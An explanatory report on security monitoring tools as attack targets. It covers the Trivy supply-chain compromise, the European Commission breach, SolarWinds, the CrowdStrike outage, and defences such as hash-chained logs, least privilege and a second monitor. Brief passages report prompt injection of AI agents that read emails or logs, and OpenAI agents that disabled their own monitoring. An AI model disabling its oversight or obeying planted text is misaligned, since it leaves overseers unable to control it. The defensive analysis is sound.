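An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a breach costs $4 million at a well-run company and $6 million at a badly run one, whether or not the company automates. Half of all companies are well run, and 80% of those automate, compared with 20% of the badly run ones. The average breach then costs $4.4 million at companies that automate and $5.6 million at those that don't, so automation appears to save $1.2 million even though it saves nothing.

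Such differences can also hide a real benefit. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports that 68% of the Indian organisations surveyed made limited or no use of security AI and automation. The average breach in India cost 255 million rupees, well below the global average. If Indian organisations make up a large share of those without automation, they lower that group's average cost. The study also leaves out organisations that avoided a breach. If automation prevents the easier attacks, the automation users left in the sample are those that suffered harder ones.

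IBM's figure combines many uses of AI and automation, so even if the $1.93 million saving is real, it doesn't show how much came from automatic containment. A security company could measure the effect of containment better by turning on automatic isolation for a random half of the customers who ask for it. After a year, it could compare the two groups' losses from theft and the hours of work they lost to mistaken isolations.

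## When the monitoring system is itself attacked

Software that can isolate a machine or disable an account is also useful to intruders if they can take control of it. Even a tool that only reads records can help them, because it may hold passwords or keys and because defenders tend to believe its reports.

### Why attackers target security tools

EDR software has to observe every program on a computer, including those that run as administrator. Part of it therefore usually runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can read or change almost anything on the machine. Organisations also install the same tool on nearly all their computers. If the hospital runs EDR on 2,000 computers and controls it from one console, an intruder who takes over the console can give orders to all 2,000 without breaking into each one separately.

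Some security tools hold secrets, such as the key a scanner needs to check cloud servers for weaknesses. The scanner may also run alongside other software whose keys it can read. Most security tools update themselves frequently because new attacks keep appearing. Customers rarely inspect these updates, so a supplier's mistake, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, can reach thousands of organisations before anyone checks the update.

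Monitoring tools also have to read text that attackers write. An intruder chooses the wording of an email, the names of files and part of a web request, and all of this may end up in the logs.

Monitoring can fail in four ways as a result:

- The tool is the entry point. An intruder compromises it, or its supplier, and uses its access to get into the organisation.
- An intruder switches the tool off or blocks its messages, so that the SOC receives no alerts.
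- The tool keeps running, but an intruder has altered its records or written something that leads it to the wrong conclusion.
- One fault reaches every customer at once. This doesn't require an attacker.

A disabled tool or a falsified record can hide a breach completely. When attackers use a security tool only as an entry point, the organisation's other monitoring may still work, as happened at the European Commission in March 2026.

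### The compromise of Trivy

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known flaws but doesn't watch for intruders. Many development teams run it automatically whenever they change their code, on systems that often have access to passwords and cloud keys.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, traces the attack to late February. Intruders exploited a faulty setting in the automated system that releases new versions of Trivy and took a key with extensive permissions. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its keys, but some of the old ones still worked.

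According to Mondoo, another security company, the team took a few days to replace the old keys and didn't revoke them all at once, so the intruders could have used an old key to read the new ones. Replacing keys one by one keeps automated work running, which may be why the team did it that way. Revoking every key first would have halted releases for a while, but it would have left the intruders without a working key to read the new ones.

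At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the intruders began distributing code that stole credentials. They published an infected release of Trivy through the official channels. They also replaced the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that teams use to run the scanner, so a team that requested an older version could receive the malicious code. Microsoft (2026) reports that the infected software still ran the normal scan, so users got the results they expected, with no sign of the theft.

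The Trivy team identified the attack in just under three hours. By Aqua's figures, the malicious release was available for about three hours and 20 minutes, and the altered add-on for nearly 12 hours. The response was much faster than the days or weeks in most of Mandiant's cases. But the scanner runs automatically, so many organisations could run the malicious code in those hours.

The intruders still had access, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that compromised copies were available at times on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. Containment had failed twice, both times because the intruders kept a way back in.

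The attackers also interfered with the response. InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* reports that they deleted earlier discussions of the incident and flooded others with spam, which made it harder to warn users. CISA's testers did something comparable at organisation A, where they read the security staff's email. A SOC that communicates through the systems it is defending may need a printed phone list.

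Microsoft later found the same campaign in other developer tools. These included KICS, another security scanner, on 23 March, and LiteLLM, which programs use to connect to language models, a day later. Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its paid products. It builds them in separate systems and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

### The European Commission breach

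The European Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy, received through normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, has high confidence that the intruder used this version to obtain a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The malicious code had appeared that evening, so the intruder obtained the key within about six hours.

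The key came with management rights over other Commission accounts. That same day, the intruder used a well-known tool to search for more secrets, created another key for an existing user to make the activity harder to notice, and began to explore.

On 24 March the Commission's security operations centre received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account compromise and an unusually large volume of network traffic. It began responding that day, and by the end of 25 March it had secured the stolen key and disabled the new keys. On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data (340 gigabytes uncompressed).

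| Link in the chain | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The Commission had records of cloud requests, account activity and traffic | Worked |
| Detection | Alerts came on 24 March, five days after entry | Worked, but late |
| Triage | The SOC treated the alerts as an incident the same day | Worked |
| Authorisation and action | Staff disabled the keys by 25 March | Worked, possibly too late |
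| Protecting the data | The intruder took at least 91.7 GB, compressed | Failed for that data |

The Commission lost the data even though its SOC detected the intrusion faster than most victims do. It took five days, while the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases was nine for organisations that detected an intrusion themselves. Its analysts also didn't dismiss the alerts, unlike those at the Department of Homeland Security, who dismissed theirs two months later.

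CERT-EU doesn't say when the intruder copied the data. The traffic alert suggests that a large transfer was under way, or had just finished, on 24 March. Over the hospital's connection of 100 megabits a second, 91.7 gigabytes would take about two hours to copy, and the uncompressed 340 gigabytes about seven and a half, though a cloud connection can be much faster. If the alert appeared as the copying began, a response the next day would probably have been too late to save any of the data. If the intruder was copying more slowly, disabling the keys may have prevented a much larger theft.

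The response may also have protected other accounts. The stolen key could have let the intruder move into them, but investigators had found no sign of this when CERT-EU published its report. The intruder didn't alter any websites or take them offline.

An earlier alert would have helped more than a faster response to the alerts of 24 March. CERT-EU now advises organisations to search their Amazon logs for use of the secret-searching tool and for new keys on existing users. The intruder used the tool on 19 March and apparently created the extra key the same day. An alert on either could have given the Commission several more days. Administrators also create keys for good reasons, so alerts on new keys would include some false alarms, but probably few for accounts that seldom get new keys.

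The breach affected the data of up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, 42 of them inside the Commission. CERT-EU found names, usernames and email addresses in the published files. There were also at least 51,992 files related to outgoing email, mostly automatic notifications with little content. Some were replies to messages that had bounced, and these may include text written by members of the public.

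The Commission initially described the damage as smaller. Agence Europe's *New cyber attack targeting europa.eu platform* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying on 30 March that the data was "already in the public domain". CERT-EU's later analysis doesn't support this. The spokesperson may have been relying on an early assessment, since examining 340 gigabytes of databases takes a long time.

This breach is easy to confuse with a later one, described in ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). In those incidents, which the Commission first detected on 22 October, attackers took names and email addresses from a training website.

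### SolarWinds

The best-known earlier case involved Orion, a product that organisations use to monitor the performance of their networks, sold by the American company SolarWinds. Orion needs access to many of the devices it monitors, so it often holds their passwords. In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. The US government later linked the intruders to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

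Fewer than 18,000 customers installed the affected updates, according to SolarWinds. The intruders used the backdoor against only a small share of them. In early 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Choosing so few targets presumably helped the intruders stay hidden, since each break-in was another chance for someone to notice.

The backdoored Orion updates went out from March 2020, but the public didn't learn of them until December. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the backdoor while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. One of its first clues was that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login checks. This clue was useful because it didn't depend on Orion. A compromised monitor can't be relied on to report its own compromise, but an unrelated system may record what the intruder does next.

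The intruders at SolarWinds altered the product before the company released it, and their backdoor stayed in it for months. Trivy's intruders used stolen keys to publish their own code, which the Trivy team found the same day. Both groups took advantage of customers who had good reason to install the supplier's updates promptly.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its EDR software a file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file required the software to compare 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. A fault in CrowdStrike's pre-release checks had let the file through.

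The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, which need EDR more than most organizations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed and couldn't restart. On many of them, someone had to delete the file by hand. If the hospital had 2,000 such computers and each repair took 15 minutes, the repairs would take 500 hours of work, and each computer would be unable to run EDR or anything else until it was repaired.

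Some customers had chosen to receive new versions of the software late to avoid this kind of problem. They still got the faulty file because the setting covered the program, not the files that define what it looks for. CrowdStrike distributed those files quickly so that customers could detect new attacks within hours. It has since begun to release them in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

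Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a mistake. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them and could have stopped the release. However, the other 99% would also get every useful file an hour later. That delay matters little for most new attacks, but it gives a fast criminal enough time to move from the first machine to others.

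The outage shows how much damage one security supplier can accidentally do to its customers, even though no intruder was involved and no data was stolen. An intruder who controlled the same update system could do at least as much damage.

### When a sensor goes silent

An intruder with administrator access may try to switch off the EDR on the hospital's records server before copying anything. Many products make this difficult by requiring approval from the central console, but that protection fails if the intruder controls the console. CISA has seen security tools disabled in attacks by AI agents, and it advises defenders to watch for this.

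The simplest way to do this is to have each sensor send a short message every minute and raise an alarm when, say, five in a row fail to arrive. The base rate is again a problem, because laptops lose their connection all the time. If each of the hospital's 2,000 laptops drops out unexpectedly once a week, the SOC will get about 286 alarms a day, nearly all of them harmless. The method suits the hospital's servers much better, because they are supposed to run continuously. If there are 100 servers and each stops unexpectedly twice a year, the SOC will get about one alarm every two days, and an analyst can check them all.

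A sensor may also keep sending these messages after it has stopped recording anything useful. To catch this, the hospital can run a harmless test on each server to trigger a specific alert, then check that the alert reaches the SIEM. This tests everything between the sensor and the central store, including the rule that raises the alert. A careful intruder could let the test through and suppress everything else, so it helps to vary the test and its timing.

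### Protecting the evidence

Intruders who can't silence a sensor may try to change what it has recorded. Keeping copies in a central store helps only if the intruders can't change the copies too. CISA's November guidance recommends a separate SIEM that defenders both monitor and protect from tampering. The SIEM also needs its own logins, because if staff reach it with their usual accounts, an intruder who takes over the hospital's Windows network may be able to open it and delete the copies.

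Copying records to a central store protects evidence only if the sensor recorded it accurately. An intruder who completely controls a machine can use it to send false records to the store. The records from before the takeover are therefore the most reliable, and they often show how the intruder got in.

A hash chain makes it possible to find out whether someone has altered stored records. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters, called its hash. With a good function, nobody can in practice find different data that gives the same hash. In a chained log, the system calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

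hash n = H(hash n−1, record n)

Suppose record 501 of 1,000 shows that the technician's account copied 30,000 patient files, and an intruder changes the number to 30. When the hospital recalculates the chain, hash 501 and every hash after it will be different.

An intruder who controls the log could recalculate those 500 hashes and save the new values so that the chain looks intact again. The hospital therefore has to copy the latest hash often to somewhere the intruder can't reach. If its computers write a million records a day, as in Axelsson's example, and it copies one hash an hour, the intruder can rewrite up to about 42,000 recent records without causing a mismatch. Copying one every minute reduces this to about 700.

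The chain reveals changes to the log but can't prevent them. After a mismatch, the hospital knows that someone has tampered with the log, but it needs a second copy to learn that the original number was 30,000. An intruder can also delete the whole log, which is easy to notice but damages the investigation just as much. If a record is already false when the sensor writes it to the chain, it will pass every later check.

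Genuine records can mislead too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries issued jointly, warns that malicious instructions in an email can manipulate an agent that monitors email. A language model that reads logs faces the same risk when an intruder has written part of the text. A hash chain does not protect against this, because nobody has altered the record.

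### Limiting what a tool can do

Defenders can assume that a tool will sometimes be compromised or misled, and limit the harm it can do, mainly by giving it only the permissions it needs. A scanner that checks code for flaws does not need permission to manage cloud accounts. If the key stolen from the Commission had only let its holder read a few files, the intruder would have needed another way to reach the databases.

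CERT-EU recommends restricting the permissions of keys that automated development systems use, replacing keys regularly and deleting unused ones. Aqua is moving away from long-lived keys. A short lifetime helps less if the key can create other keys, as the Commission's could, because an intruder can make a new one before the first expires.

In announcing the joint guidance, CISA (2026) says that organisations should not give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent that can only read logs and recommend a verdict may close a real alert if an intruder's text misleads it. If it can also disable accounts and edit detection rules, the same mistake could shut down a ward or stop similar alerts from appearing.

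An agent should also have no power over the software that monitors it, because it can weaken that software even without an intruder. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had done so after treating routine coding instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A monitor's permissions can be restricted only so far, because with very few it can't do much monitoring. EDR, for example, needs to both watch programs and isolate machines. The hospital can split these jobs between two systems, one that reads and one that acts. It can also limit how many machines the second system can isolate in an hour without a person's approval. The limit would slow an intruder who gained control of that system, but it would also slow the hospital's response to a real attack that had spread to many machines.

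### Checking updates

Suppliers usually sign their updates with a secret key, so that the customer's computer can check that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since. This check could have exposed the altered Trivy add-on, because the original code was signed and the intruders' replacements weren't. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the intruders added their backdoor to Orion before the company signed it, so the update carried a genuine signature. It would not have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file either, because that file did come from CrowdStrike.

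Aqua and Microsoft advise teams to specify code by its hash instead of by a version label. The intruders could move a label to different code, but they couldn't make that code match the old hash. A team that did this with the Trivy add-on before 19 March would have kept running the safe version, but someone would have had to choose each new version to get later security fixes.

Another option is to wait before installing new releases. The malicious Trivy release was available for less than four hours, so a customer who always waited a day would never have received it. Aqua's delay helped protect its own paid products. But a rule about new releases wouldn't have stopped the altered add-on, which appeared under old version labels. A day's wait wouldn't have helped against the SolarWinds backdoor either, because it went unnoticed for about nine months.

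Waiting also works only if someone else installs the update first and notices the problem. It is dangerous when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and CISA wants organisations to patch such flaws promptly. The hospital might reasonably install urgent fixes for internet-facing equipment at once and wait a day or two before installing a new version of a scanner.

### A second monitor

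If one monitor may fail, the hospital can add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same intrusions.

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of intrusions. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given intrusion is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, if each misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ (where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss the same intrusions), then

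chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both monitors miss an intrusion is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 intrusions, both would miss 55, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The second monitor misses 10% of all intrusions but 55% of those the first one misses.

Monitoring products often miss the same attacks. Two products may read the same telemetry, so neither can detect an intruder on a router that sends no logs. They may also use the same published rules or the same language model. The five agents in the ALERT-BENCH test all ran on GPT-4.1 with the same search tools. Based on their individual miss rates, about nine of the 225 attack alerts would have got past all five if their mistakes had been independent, but 26 did. Some alerts were probably harder for any agent, but that would also cause correlated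 misses in a working SOC.

A weaker second monitor can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if its misses are independent of the first monitor's. If the first misses 10% of intrusions and the second independently misses 30%, together they miss 3% (0.1 × 0.3). A second monitor that misses only 10%, but tends to miss the same intrusions as the first, would leave 5.5% undetected. For a hospital that already runs EDR, a fairly crude network sensor might catch more of the intrusions that the existing EDR misses than a second excellent EDR product would.

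These figures cover intrusions that the monitors miss. An intruder who attacks the monitors themselves can make their failures much more correlated. If one administrator account controls both monitors, anyone who steals it can switch them both off. To be independent, the monitors would need different suppliers, separate logins, separate storage for their records, and ideally different people in charge.

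Besides its price, a second monitor brings more false alarms and another privileged tool that someone could compromise. If either monitor can raise an alarm and each raises ten false ones a day, the SOC may have to deal with 20. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, using two suppliers raises the chance of at least one to almost 2%. The hospital can keep this added risk small by choosing a second monitor that receives a copy of the network traffic and can't send commands to any other machine. An intruder who took it over could still read unencrypted traffic and suppress its alerts, but couldn't use it to shut down the records server.
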